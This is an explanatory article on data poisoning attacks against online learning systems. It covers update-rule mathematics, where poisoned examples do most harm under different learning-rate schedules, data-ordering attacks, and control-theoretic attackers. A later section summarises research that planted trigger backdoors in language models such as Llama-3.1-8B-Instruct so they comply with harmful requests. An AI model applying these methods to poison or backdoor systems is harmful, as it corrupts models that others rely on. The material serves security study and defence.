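# Data poisoning of online learning systems and what the attacker needs to know

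## What online learning is and how its data can be poisoned

In a data poisoning attack on a machine-learning system, the attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model serves the attacker's aim. In online learning, the model changes after each new example or small batch, in order of arrival, often while people are already using it. Spam filters, malware detectors and the recommendation systems of online shops can all learn this way, and much of their data comes from strangers. Attackers who can add or change examples in this stream can therefore try to steer the model while it runs. Their success depends partly on what they know about the training pipeline, which is everything between the raw data and the updated model: collection, timing, labelling, filtering, and the update rule with its settings.

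### Fixed datasets and streams

Most introductions to machine learning start from offline learning, also called batch learning. Someone gathers a dataset, the training algorithm has access to all of it, and the result is the model that fits it best. For a dataset of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, the trained model is

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w,(x_i,y_i)) + \Omega(w).$$

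Here $w$ is the list of numbers, or parameters, that make up the model. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's answer on an example gets worse, and the regulariser $\Omega$ penalises extreme parameters. For simple models this expression is bowl-shaped and has a single lowest point, so the trained model depends only on which examples are in the dataset, not their order.

Online learning has no separate training phase. In his 2026 foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), the computer scientist Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi describes training and testing as interleaved: the algorithm makes a prediction on each incoming item, receives some feedback, and only then updates its model. The most common update rule is online gradient descent, which goes back to work by Martin Zinkevich, according to *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018). Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data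 Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, write it as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla\Omega(w_t)\big).$$

A simple spam filter from *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) illustrates the symbols. The filter uses a dictionary of $d$ words. The email that arrives at step $t$ becomes a vector $x_t$ with $d$ entries, each of which is one if the corresponding word occurs in the email and zero otherwise. Its label $y_t$ is $+1$ for valid mail and $-1$ for spam. The model $w_t$ holds one weight per word. The filter adds up the weights of the words present and sends the email to the inbox if the total is positive or to the spam folder if it is negative. The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the loss on this email rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the model slightly better on this email. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of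 the update and may stay constant or shrink over time. The term $\nabla\Omega$ usually pulls all the weights mildly towards zero.

With the logistic loss, $\ell = \log(1+e^{-y\,w^\top x})$, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Leaving the regulariser aside, words absent from the email keep their weights, and every word present moves in the direction of the label by

$$\frac{\eta_t}{1+e^{\,y_t w_t^\top x_t}}.$$

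Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and an email of three dictionary words scores $+2$, so the filter delivers it and the user marks it as spam. The weight of each word falls by about 0.088, and the same email would now score about 1.74. If the email had scored $-2$, the same label would have moved each weight by only 0.012. An example changes the model much more when its label contradicts the model's prediction, so an attacker who knows the current weights can choose emails that will have a large effect.

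Feedback is often incomplete. Cesa-Bianchi mentions a spam filter that receives user feedback only on emails that reached the inbox. With bandit feedback, the learner gets information about whether its own choice was right, but none about the alternatives. Similarly, a shop may have click data only for the products it displayed.

### Poisoning a model and deceiving a finished one

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. In data poisoning, which happens during training, the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In evasion, which happens during deployment, the attacker alters an input so that the trained model gets it wrong. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" to get past a filter leaves the filter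 unchanged, while one who poisons its training data shifts its weights and so changes how it treats every later email. The taxonomy has a separate category, model poisoning, for attacks that tamper with the parameters directly.

The training and test stages are harder to separate in an online learner, because the same email can be both a test input and a training example. If the pipeline treats a delivered email as valid unless someone reports it, the "pr1ze" message first evades the filter and then, if nobody reports it, trains the filter to accept similar messages.

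An attacker can poison a spam filter without access to its labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack in which Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate mail. Under the update rule above, the recipient's honest label of $-1$ would lower the weight of each of those words, and legitimate mail containing them would start going to the spam folder. Nelson and colleagues attacked a Bayesian filter with a different training rule, but the mechanism is similar. NIST calls an attack "clean-label" poisoning when someone other than the attacker assigns the labels.

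The mathematical theory of online learning already allows for hostile data, which might suggest that the problem is solved. Orabona measures a learner by its regret, the gap between its total loss and the total loss of some fixed model $u$ on the same stream:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(u) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(w_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(u).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss on example $t$ and $T$ is the length of the stream. A no-regret algorithm keeps this gap growing more slowly than $T$ for every fixed $u$, whatever the data, and online gradient descent achieves this for convex losses with suitable step sizes. But both sums include the poisoned examples. If losses are never negative, rearranging the terms gives a bound on the learner's excess loss over $u$ on the clean examples alone:

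$$\text{excess loss on clean examples} \;\le\; \mathrm{Regret}_T(u) + \sum_{t\ \text{poisoned}} \ell_t(u).$$

This guarantee protects the average over a long stream when the poisoned examples are few and the loss on each is limited. The protection weakens as the attacker adds more examples on which a good filter does badly. Because the guarantee covers a total over time, it gives no assurance about the model in use on any particular day, including the last.

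### The attacker's goal, capability and knowledge

Besides the stage of the attack, the NIST taxonomy classifies poisoning attackers by their goal, capability and knowledge.

NIST groups goals by what the attacker breaks. An availability attack degrades the model on all inputs until it is of little use. An integrity attack makes the model produce the predictions the attacker wants, and for poisoning this usually means a small set of chosen inputs or a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. (A third group, privacy attacks, aims to extract information.) Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, express such goals as a cost that the attacker tries to keep low at every step. Writing $\theta$ for the learner's parameters, they give three examples:

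- $\|\theta-\theta^\dagger\|$, the distance to a target model $\theta^\dagger$ that the attacker has picked in advance;
- $-\|\theta-\hat\theta\|$, which falls as the learner moves away from a good model $\hat\theta$;
- $\ell(\theta,z^\dagger)$, the loss on a special example $z^\dagger$ that carries the label the attacker wants.

Zhang and colleagues call the last of these a backdoor attack. It needs no trigger, so it could equally be classed as targeted poisoning under the NIST definitions.

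Capability covers what the attacker can touch and how much of it. Some attackers can rewrite examples that other people produced, while others can only add their own. Some control the labels. Researchers usually cap the damage with an attack budget, either as a maximum number $K$ of examples or as a price on each change. Zhang and colleagues take the second route: their attacker minimises $\lambda$ times the goal cost plus the size of the change to the current example, where the weight $\lambda$ expresses how much the attacker cares about the goal. A filter narrows the options further, since only examples inside its feasible set, the set of examples that it lets through, can affect the model. (Optimisation textbooks use the same term for the set of models the learner may choose from.)

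For knowledge, the NIST taxonomy has three levels:

- A white-box attacker has "full knowledge about the ML system", including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model was trained, though they may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs.
- Grey-box covers the range in between. One such attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, another knows the whole model but not its training data, and a third has only similar data and the way the system turns raw inputs into features.

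These levels suit a dataset that is complete before training starts. In a stream, "the training data" can mean either the examples that have already arrived or all the examples that ever will. Two attackers with identical knowledge of the learner can differ completely in what they know about future data.

### Semi-online, fully-online and clairvoyant attacks

Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of attack by when harm counts. Let $f(w)$ measure how well a model $w$ serves the attacker, for instance by its error rate. In a semi-online attack, the learner trains online but only the final model matters, so the attacker maximises $f(w_T)$. This would apply to a firm that trains a spam classifier in one pass over a year of reported mail and then builds the finished version into a phone app. In a fully-online attack, harm accumulates over all the models used during training, so the attacker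 maximises $\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$. Wang and Chaudhuri's example is a tool that predicts stock-price changes and keeps learning from the market. A bad model costs its user money while it is in use, even if the tool later recovers.

Zhang and colleagues use "clairvoyant" for attackers who act step by step but know all the future input data in advance. This is mostly an idealisation, but it can happen in practice. For example, a contractor who prepares an archive of labelled emails has seen the whole file before the learner processes any of it. Both of Wang and Chaudhuri's attackers are clairvoyant in this sense, since they know the entire stream and its order.

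*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) kept the earlier names "semi-online" and "fully-online" but added different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and capability to each. Results with the same label can therefore concern quite different attackers.

| Attacker | Knows of the stream | May change | Harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|
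| Wang and Chaudhuri, both settings | All of it, in order | Up to $K$ existing examples, anywhere | On the final model, or summed over all models |
| Wang and colleagues, semi-online | All the clean data | Inserts up to $K$ examples, anywhere | On the final model |
| Wang and colleagues, fully-online | Data up to the current step | Inserts examples at positions set in advance | Loss on clean examples, summed over the stream |
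| Zhang and colleagues | Data up to the current step | The current example, at a price | Summed over all models, with later ones discounted |

### What changes for the attacker, and why knowledge matters

When training data arrives as a stream, the attacker's problem changes in four ways. The order of the examples matters, so the same poisoned email can have a different effect in January than in June. Clean data that arrives later can undo the damage. The attacker can see the effect of one poisoned example before choosing the next, and Zhang and colleagues think this makes online poisoning potentially more severe than offline poisoning. The attacker usually cannot see what data will come next.

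Most published attacks nevertheless assume an attacker who knows nearly everything about the learner. Wang and colleagues called this white-box setting a common assumption in data poisoning. In 2019 they could point to only one study in a general black-box setting, and they described its methods as computationally inefficient. One reason for the white-box assumption is an old rule of security engineering that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Wang and Chaudhuri appeal to this rule and add that adversaries can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues give the related reason that white-box analysis tests a system against the worst case.

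Both reasons are good ones for someone designing a defence, because a filter that withstands a fully informed attacker should withstand an ignorant one with the same powers. They are less helpful for estimating danger, because an attack that works with complete knowledge may fail for an outsider, and attackers are usually outsiders. Vassilev and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the most practical, since they need only the interfaces open to any user. The limited evidence about real attackers also suggests that they use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images and had not used optimisation. These were evasion attacks, so they are only indirect evidence about poisoning.

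The rule against secrecy also supports only part of the white-box assumption. It justifies supposing that the attacker knows the update rule, the learning rate and the filter, because these are design choices that someone could leak or work out. It doesn't extend to next week's emails, which the operator isn't keeping secret because nobody has written them yet. An attack that depends on knowing those emails needs some other justification.

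## How one poisoned example affects later models

An attacker who knows the whole stream can calculate in advance how changing one example will alter the final model. The change first shifts the model that the learner produces from that example. Every later update then starts from a slightly different model, so the shift carries forward, usually shrinking with each update. How much remains at the end depends on the learning rate, the position of the example and the data that comes after it.

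### Following a change through the updates

Suppose the attacker alters the input $x_i$ very slightly. By the chain rule of calculus, the effect on the final model $w_T$ is a product with one factor for each update:

$$\frac{\partial w_T}{\partial x_i} = \left(\prod_{s=i+1}^{T-1}\frac{\partial w_{s+1}}{\partial w_s}\right)\frac{\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor on the far right is the immediate effect of the example on the next model. The factors inside the brackets, with the latest update on the left, measure how strongly each model depends on the one before it. Differentiating the update rule gives

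$$\frac{\partial w_{s+1}}{\partial w_s} = I - \eta_s H_s,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_s$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the loss and regulariser at step $s$. The Hessian measures curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. For logistic regression with the regulariser $\Omega(w)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, it is

$$H_s = \lambda I + p_s(1-p_s)\,x_s x_s^\top,$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. (The appendix of Wang and Chaudhuri has $2\lambda$ in place of $\lambda$, which doesn't match the regulariser they state.)

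In a spam filter, later mail therefore reduces the shift caused by the poisoned email in two ways. The regulariser shrinks the shift a little at every step. A later email shrinks it further if it shares words with the poisoned one. This second effect is strongest when the filter's predicted probability $p_s$ for the later email is near one half, where $p_s(1-p_s)$ is largest. Mail on other subjects barely changes the weights of the poisoned words. An attacker who cannot see the later emails can only estimate how much the shift will shrink.

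Attacks on offline learners avoid the long product. A fully trained offline model sits at the minimum of its training objective, where the gradient is zero. If $x_i$ changes, the minimum has to move so that the gradient stays zero, and solving for this movement gives

$$\frac{\partial \hat w}{\partial x_i} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\nabla_w \ell(\hat w,(x_i,y_i)),$$

with $H$ now the Hessian of the whole objective. Earlier papers on offline poisoning used a more general form of these optimality conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The shortcut fails for an online learner because its final model is wherever the last step happened to leave it. The gradient there is usually not zero, so there is no equation to solve. The formula also has no place for the position of an example. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training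 Data Influence*, make the same objection to influence functions, a popular method of estimating what a trained model owes to each training example. Two identical examples always get the same score, even if one came first and the other last.

Multiplying out the full product separately for every example would be slow, but neighbouring examples share most of their factors. Wang and Chaudhuri therefore work backwards from the end. If $F(w_T)$ is a smooth version of the attacker's goal, they start with $\xi_{T-1} = \partial F/\partial w_T$ and repeat

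$$\xi_i = \xi_{i+1}\,\frac{\partial w_{i+2}}{\partial w_{i+1}}, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \xi_i\,\frac{\partial w_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}.$$

Each step of the backward pass multiplies a vector of length $d$ by a $d \times d$ matrix, which takes about $d^2$ operations, so one pass over a stream of $T$ examples gives all the gradients in $O(Td^2)$ time. With 400 examples, this takes about 400 products, while a separate pass for each example would take about 80,000 in total. The attacker has to run the learner forwards first, because the matrices depend on the learner's model at each step.

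### A running estimate

The influence of the learning rate is easiest to see in an invented example, which comes from none of the papers discussed here. A learner keeps a running estimate $m$ of some quantity, such as the average length of an email, and moves it towards each new value $x_t$ by the learning rate:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \eta_t(x_t - m_{t-1}) = (1-\eta_t)\,m_{t-1} + \eta_t x_t.$$

This is online gradient descent on the loss $\frac12(m-x_t)^2$, which has a curvature of 1. The value $x_i$ enters the estimate with weight $\eta_i$, and every later update multiplies that weight by $1-\eta_s$. Its weight in the final estimate is therefore

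$$a_i = \eta_i \prod_{s=i+1}^{T} (1-\eta_s).$$

With a constant rate of 0.1, value $i$ has weight $0.1 \times 0.9^{T-i}$ in the final estimate. The last value has weight 0.1, and the value 50 steps earlier has weight $0.1 \times 0.9^{50}$, or about 0.0005. An attacker can therefore move the final estimate most by poisoning the last value.

With the rate $1/t$, each factor $1-1/s$ equals $(s-1)/s$, and the product collapses:

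$$a_i = \frac{1}{i}\cdot\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+1}{i+2}\cdots\frac{T-1}{T} = \frac{1}{T}.$$

All the values weigh the same, the estimate is the ordinary average, and position doesn't matter.

A rate of $0.25/t$ has the same shape but is four times smaller, and this is enough to reverse the attacker's preference. Over 400 steps the first value has weight

$$a_1 = 0.25\prod_{s=2}^{400}\left(1-\frac{0.25}{s}\right) \approx 0.25 \times 0.243 \approx 0.06,$$

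while the last has $0.25/400$, or about 0.0006. The first value counts almost a hundred times as much because the later steps are too small to overwrite it. More generally, with a rate of $c/t$ the weight of example $i$ is roughly proportional to $i^{\,c-1}$. Early examples dominate if $c$ is below 1 and late ones if it is above.

### Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments

Wang and Chaudhuri used the backward recursion to attack online logistic regression. Their attacker is white-box and clairvoyant, and can rewrite up to $K$ examples as long as every feature stays between $-1$ and 1. This feature bound is a much cruder restriction than the outlier filters Wang and colleagues studied a year later.

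The attacker's goal was a high error rate, but error rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Wang and Chaudhuri replaced it with the logistic loss on 200 validation examples. A search that simply raises this loss can get stuck at a model that gives every input the same label. To avoid this, they flipped all the validation labels and searched for training data that makes the model fit the flipped set, a method they call label inversion. This gives the attacker a definite wrong model to aim for. Wang and Chaudhuri also noticed that replacing $(x,y)$ with $(-x,-y)$ leaves the update unchanged, so the attacker can leave the training labels alone and search only over the features.

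The hardest choice is which examples to change, because there are far too many combinations to try them all. Wang and Chaudhuri propose three ways of choosing:

- In the Incremental attack, the attacker repeatedly finds the example with the largest gradient and moves it a small step in the most harmful direction. This ends when $K$ different examples have changed or the search reaches its limit on steps. It is slow and can get stuck.
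- In the Interval attack, the attacker takes a block of $K$ consecutive examples, optimises them together, and repeats this for blocks elsewhere in the stream. The attacker keeps the block that does the most harm.
- In the Teach-and-Reinforce attack, the attacker spends a share $\alpha$ of the budget on the first examples and spreads the rest evenly over the remaining stream. Wang and Chaudhuri tried shares of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where 0 means even spacing throughout.

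Wang and Chaudhuri compared these with two simpler attackers. The first doesn't know that order matters, so it makes poisoned examples with a method for offline learners and puts them at random positions. The second only flips the labels of $K$ examples at the start, at the end or at random positions, and they report whichever placement did best.

The experiments used four datasets: artificial points from two overlapping clouds, handwritten ones and sevens from MNIST, pictures of sandals and boots from Fashion-MNIST, and emails from Spambase. Each stream had 400 examples, and each result is an average over 8 runs. The learner started from a classifier trained on separate data, and its accuracy on a clean stream was above 90% in every case. On the first three datasets, the three learning-rate schedules were a constant rate of 0.005, "Slow Decay" of $0.1/\sqrt{t}$, and "Fast Decay" of $0.1/(\lambda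 t)$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, Fast Decay is $0.25/t$, the last rate in the running estimate. Spambase had the same Slow Decay, but a constant rate of 0.01 and a Fast Decay of $0.5/t$.

The attackers chose these positions:

| Attack and setting | Fast Decay | Constant | Slow Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, semi-online | Start | End | End |
| Incremental, fully-online | Start | Start, or spread out | Start, or spread out |
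| Interval, semi-online | Start | End | End |
| Interval, fully-online | Start | Start | Start |
| Teach-and-Reinforce, semi-online | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0$ |
| Teach-and-Reinforce, fully-online | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 0.25$ or $0.75$ | $\alpha = 0$ or $0.75$ |

The table gives two answers where results differed between datasets. In the fully-online Incremental attack, for example, the changes clustered at the start for the artificial points and Spambase but were more spread out for the two image datasets. The semi-online Teach-and-Reinforce rows show even spacing because the method cannot concentrate changes at the end of the stream, and even spacing is the closest it can get.

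Incremental and Interval did the most damage overall in the semi-online setting, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most in the fully-online one. The best of the three attacks beat both simpler attackers, although even these three were not very effective on the artificial points. All three did the most damage under Fast Decay. Wang and Chaudhuri also conclude that the semi-online setting may be easier to attack. These results are for small linear classifiers on short streams and an attacker who knows everything.

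### Testing the explanation for fast decay

Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a learner is vulnerable when its model depends heavily on a few examples, which would explain both findings. Under Fast Decay, the model depends heavily on the first few examples. In the semi-online setting, only one model counts, and it may depend on fewer examples than all the models do together.

As a rough check, the next table gives the weights of examples in the running estimate after 400 steps, for Wang and Chaudhuri's main learning-rate schedules and, for comparison, a constant rate of 0.1. The last two columns assume an attacker who controls the 40 best-placed examples, a tenth of the stream. One shows their combined weight in the final estimate, as in a semi-online attack. The other shows their combined weight averaged over all 400 estimates, as in a fully-online attack.

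| Rate at step $t$ | First example | Last example | Best 40, final estimate | Best 40, all estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| $0.1/\sqrt{t}$ | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| $0.25/t$ | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 0.38 | 0.48 |

The positions agree well with the experiments. The best place to attack the final estimate is the start under Fast Decay and the end under the other schedules. To attack all the estimates, the start is best in every case where position makes much difference. The explanation for Fast Decay is also supported, since 40 examples can have twice as much weight in the final estimate under Fast Decay as under the other two schedules that Wang and Chaudhuri tried.

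However, constant rates are not necessarily safe. At a constant rate of 0.1, the last 40 examples make up nearly the whole estimate, though Wang and Chaudhuri's constant rate was twenty times smaller. Rates that shrink like $1/t$ are also not always dangerous. If the loss has curvature $h$, the weight of example $i$ under a rate of $c/t$ is roughly proportional to $i^{\,ch-1}$, so early examples have more weight only when $ch < 1$. A common choice in theory is $1/(\lambda t)$, which would give early examples no advantage because the regulariser guarantees a curvature of at least $\lambda$. Wang and Chaudhuri multiplied this rate by 0.1 on most datasets, which gave early examples an advantage in directions where the curvature is low.

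The running estimate gives less support to the explanation for the semi-online setting. In it, the final model is clearly more exposed than the average model only under the two constant rates. Under Slow Decay there is little difference, and under Fast Decay the average model is more exposed, because early poison has its greatest weight before later data dilutes it. A real classifier could still behave as Wang and Chaudhuri suggest, because it forgets faster than the running estimate in directions where the curvature is above 1, and its error rate need not rise in proportion to the weight of the poison. Alternatively, the fully-online attacker may face a harder search, since the same changes have to harm many models at once.

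### Averaging the models

Since they blame dependence on a few examples, Wang and Chaudhuri recommend learners in which no model depends heavily on a few inputs. Their example is to use the average of recent models instead of the newest one:

$$\bar w_t = \frac{2}{t}\sum_{s=t/2}^{t} w_s.$$

They did not test this and left its vulnerability as an open question.

In the running estimate, averaging greatly reduces the effect of late poison. At a constant rate of 0.1, the heaviest single example in the final estimate has weight 0.1. Averaging the last 200 estimates lowers that maximum to about 0.005 and the combined weight of the 40 best-placed examples from 0.99 to about 0.20. An attacker can then no longer take over the model with a burst of examples just before someone uses it.

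Averaging does not help with the schedule that Wang and Chaudhuri found most vulnerable. At $0.25/t$, it slightly raises the weight of the first example, from 0.061 to 0.066, and that of the first 40 from 0.38 to 0.41. The older estimates in the average are closer to the start of the stream, so the early poison is stronger in them. A larger learning rate would be a better remedy for this schedule, perhaps with averaging to protect against poison at the end of the stream. Averaging also slows the response to legitimate changes in the data. For example, a spam filter that averages over half its history will take longer to learn a new kind of spam.

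### Attacks that only change the order

If position matters this much, an attacker may be able to do harm just by reordering clean data. When the running estimate is updated twice at a constant rate $\eta$, with honest values $x_1$ and $x_2$, swapping the values changes the result by $\eta^2(x_2-x_1)$, which is 0.01 for a rate of 0.1 and values of 0 and 1.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, developed this idea for neural networks. Their targets learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the update rule to small batches from a stored dataset and usually passes through the dataset many times. Each pass is an epoch. For $N$ batches with losses $L_1,\dots,L_N$ and starting parameters $\theta_1$, they expand one epoch as

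$$\theta_{N+1} = \theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j}\nabla L_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2 L_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_1) + O(N^3\eta^3).$$

The first sum is the same in any order, but the double sum depends on the order because it pairs each batch with those before it. The double sum has a factor of $\eta^2$, so with a larger learning rate, the attacker can change the model more by reordering the batches.

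Calculating this term for a large network takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues used a simpler rule. The attacker sits between the stored data and the learner, and during the first epoch trains a small surrogate model on the same batches. The attacker then sorts the data by the surrogate's loss, for instance from easy to hard or alternating between the two extremes. Batch reordering keeps the contents of each batch together, while batch reshuffling sorts the individual examples, so whole batches may consist of easy or hard ones.

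Reshuffling cut the best test accuracy of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, from about 91% to between 26% and 31%. Those best models came from the first epoch, when the attacker was still only observing the data, and later models were close to random guessing. On AGNews, a collection of news articles, the effect ranged from almost no loss of accuracy to a drop from 91% to 57%, depending on the sorting rule.

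The evidence on reordering whole batches is weaker. Reordering lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 78% and 80%, but in those runs the attacker kept reusing the data from the first epoch. When the pipeline drew fresh data in every epoch, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point at the same batch size. Much of the damage seems to have come from the repetition. On AGNews, reordering hardly affected accuracy in either setup.

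The harm can outlast the attack. Shumailov and colleagues interfered with a CIFAR-10 network only in its tenth epoch, and when they sorted the batches from low to high loss, performance was still 3% lower at epoch 100. Reordering batches was not enough to plant a backdoor, so the attacker had to replace their contents with ordinary images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with the trigger. With one large, flag-like trigger, this worked on 91% of test images for a white-box attacker and up to 68% for a black-box one, with large variation between target classes. Ordinary poisoning with altered images worked on over 99%, and the ordering attack was far less successful with a less conspicuous trigger.

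These black-box attackers don't need to know anything about the model or the data beforehand, but they do need to control the flow of data. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that the malicious code could sit in the operating system, the disk or the storage software. Someone who only sends emails to a spam filter can choose when to send their own but cannot rearrange everyone else's. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that operators who learn from stored data check where the randomness in their sampling comes from. This check doesn't apply to a learner that takes each email as it arrives, because it has no random order to check.

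An attacker who controls only a short stretch of the data has achieved much less. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to disable units in a network whose output is zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is always negative gets no gradient and may never recover. Their white-box attacker moved 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images to the front, choosing each to lower one layer's weights as much as possible at the next update. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, against 95.93% without the attack. Each condition was run only once, and moving 20 images did more harm than moving 50, so part of the difference could be chance. Adding 200 artificial images, all labelled as the same digit, did far more damage, leaving accuracy at roughly 86–88% in most conditions. The learner shuffled the data in that test, so the attack didn't depend on position.

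### Position and timing in large networks

The chain of derivatives has the same form in a neural network, but a network's loss can curve downwards in some directions. In those directions the factor $1-\eta h$ is greater than 1, so a small early change can grow instead of fading.

Wang, Song and colleagues used this product to estimate how much each batch contributed to Pythia-410M, a small language model that they trained on 1% of a large text collection. Influence was very high briefly at the start of training, then fell to a low level and gradually rose towards the end. A batch lost most of its influence when later batches resembled it, just as later emails with the same words reduce the effect of a poisoned one. However, they divided each batch's score by its learning rate. An attacker would care about the undivided score, which is smaller wherever the learning rate is small. The method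 also treats the optimiser as plain gradient descent.

Direct tests with poisoned data confirm that the learning rate matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during fine-tuning (further training of an already capable model on a smaller dataset). The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Poison at the end of fine-tuning worked well when the learning rate was constant and there were at least 100 poisoned examples. The same attack was mostly ineffective when the rate fell steadily towards zero. Spreading the poison evenly worked best under both learning rate schedules. In a test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, reducing the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

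Some of Souly and colleagues' results don't fit the running estimate. At a constant rate, 20 poisoned examples left a backdoor if they came at the start of fine-tuning but not if they came at the end, although the clean data in between should have made the later ones more effective. The researchers suspect that the clean examples made the backdoor harder to learn, but they have no good explanation.

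Backdoors also faded at very different speeds. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples reduced the success of an early attack to nearly zero. In Pythia-6.9B, which was poisoned late in its original training, success fell slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. An attacker who assumed that old examples lose influence exponentially, as they do in a running estimate with a constant update rate, could badly misjudge how long a backdoor would last and so mistime the attack.

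## Attacking without seeing future data

Attackers usually have to commit to a poisoned example before they know what data will follow it, so they cannot use Wang and Chaudhuri's backward calculation, which needs the whole stream. Zhang and colleagues instead used a method from control engineering. They treat the learner as a system the attacker steers, and future data as random disturbances the attacker can only forecast.

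### Poisoning as a control problem

A controller observes the state of a system, takes an action, pays a cost and then observes the new state. For a poisoning attack, Zhang and colleagues define these as follows:

- The state $s_t = (\theta_t, z_t)$ is the learner's current model together with the clean example that has just arrived.
- The action $a_t$ is the altered example that the attacker passes on in place of $z_t$.
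- The cost $g(s_t,a_t)$ is, as before, $\lambda$ times the distance from the attacker's aim plus the size of the alteration.

The learner updates its model to $\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, a_t)$, and the environment draws the next clean example from a fixed distribution $P$. The attacker wants a policy $\phi$, a rule that turns every state into an action, with the lowest expected total cost:

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, g(s_t, \phi(s_t))\right].$$

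The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later costs less weight. In the experiments it is 0.99, so a cost 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of the same cost now. An alteration with a high immediate cost can be worthwhile if it keeps the model close to the attacker's aim for many steps afterwards.

This attacker knows the update rule $f$, the starting model and all the data so far, but not the next data point or the distribution $P$ that it comes from. An intruder on a mail server who can rewrite each message before a spam filter trains on it might be in this position. The intruder could reproduce the filter's current weights by running the same updates.

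### Replanning at every step

Because $P$ is unknown, the attacker cannot calculate the expectation in $J$. Zhang and colleagues' attacker estimates $P$ from the examples seen so far, plus any collected before the attack, and plans as if this estimate, $\hat P_t$, were correct. The attacker carries out only the first action of the plan, then updates the estimate and makes a new plan when the next example arrives. A bad forecast therefore affects only one action before the attacker can correct it. Engineers use this method, called model predictive control, in cars, aircraft and chemical plants.

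Zhang and colleagues tried two ways of finding the plan. The first is nonlinear programming. The attacker samples one possible sequence of $h$ future examples from $\hat P_t$ and uses standard optimisation software to search for the $h$ alterations with the lowest total cost over that sequence. Averaging over several sequences would be more accurate, but the researchers found that one was enough. The search requires a formula for the learner's update, and it leaves out every cost beyond the horizon $h$.

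The second is a policy learned with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement-learning method that trains two neural networks by trial and error. One proposes an altered example for each state, and the other estimates the total cost that will follow. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy once, before the attack, and then left it unchanged. Training is slow, but afterwards each alteration takes very little computation. The method learns from how the learner responds and doesn't need the formula for $f$, so it could in principle help against an unknown learning algorithm, although the policy still takes the learner's parameters as an input.

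### Results against a clairvoyant attacker

The simplest experiment used online soft k-means, which sorts points into clusters. The learner keeps a centre for each cluster and moves every centre slightly towards each new point, with the nearest centre moving most. The data came from two overlapping bell curves centred at $-1$ and $1$. The learner's centres started at $-2$ and $2$, so clean data would pull them inwards, but the attacker wanted to move them outwards to $-3$ and $3$. The learning rate was 0.01, and the planning horizon was 100 steps.

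Zhang and colleagues compared their two methods with a clairvoyant attacker and a greedy one, which minimised only the current step's cost. The last column shows each result as a share of the clairvoyant attacker's cost reduction.

| Attacker | Total discounted cost over 500 steps | Share of clairvoyant saving |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3372 | 11% |
| Planning | 1265 | over 99% |
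| Learned policy | 1267 | over 99% |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 | 100% |

The greedy attacker altered each point only slightly, which was too little to stop the clean data from pulling the centres back. The planner and the learned policy made large alterations at first to move the centres outwards quickly, and then needed only smaller ones to keep them there.

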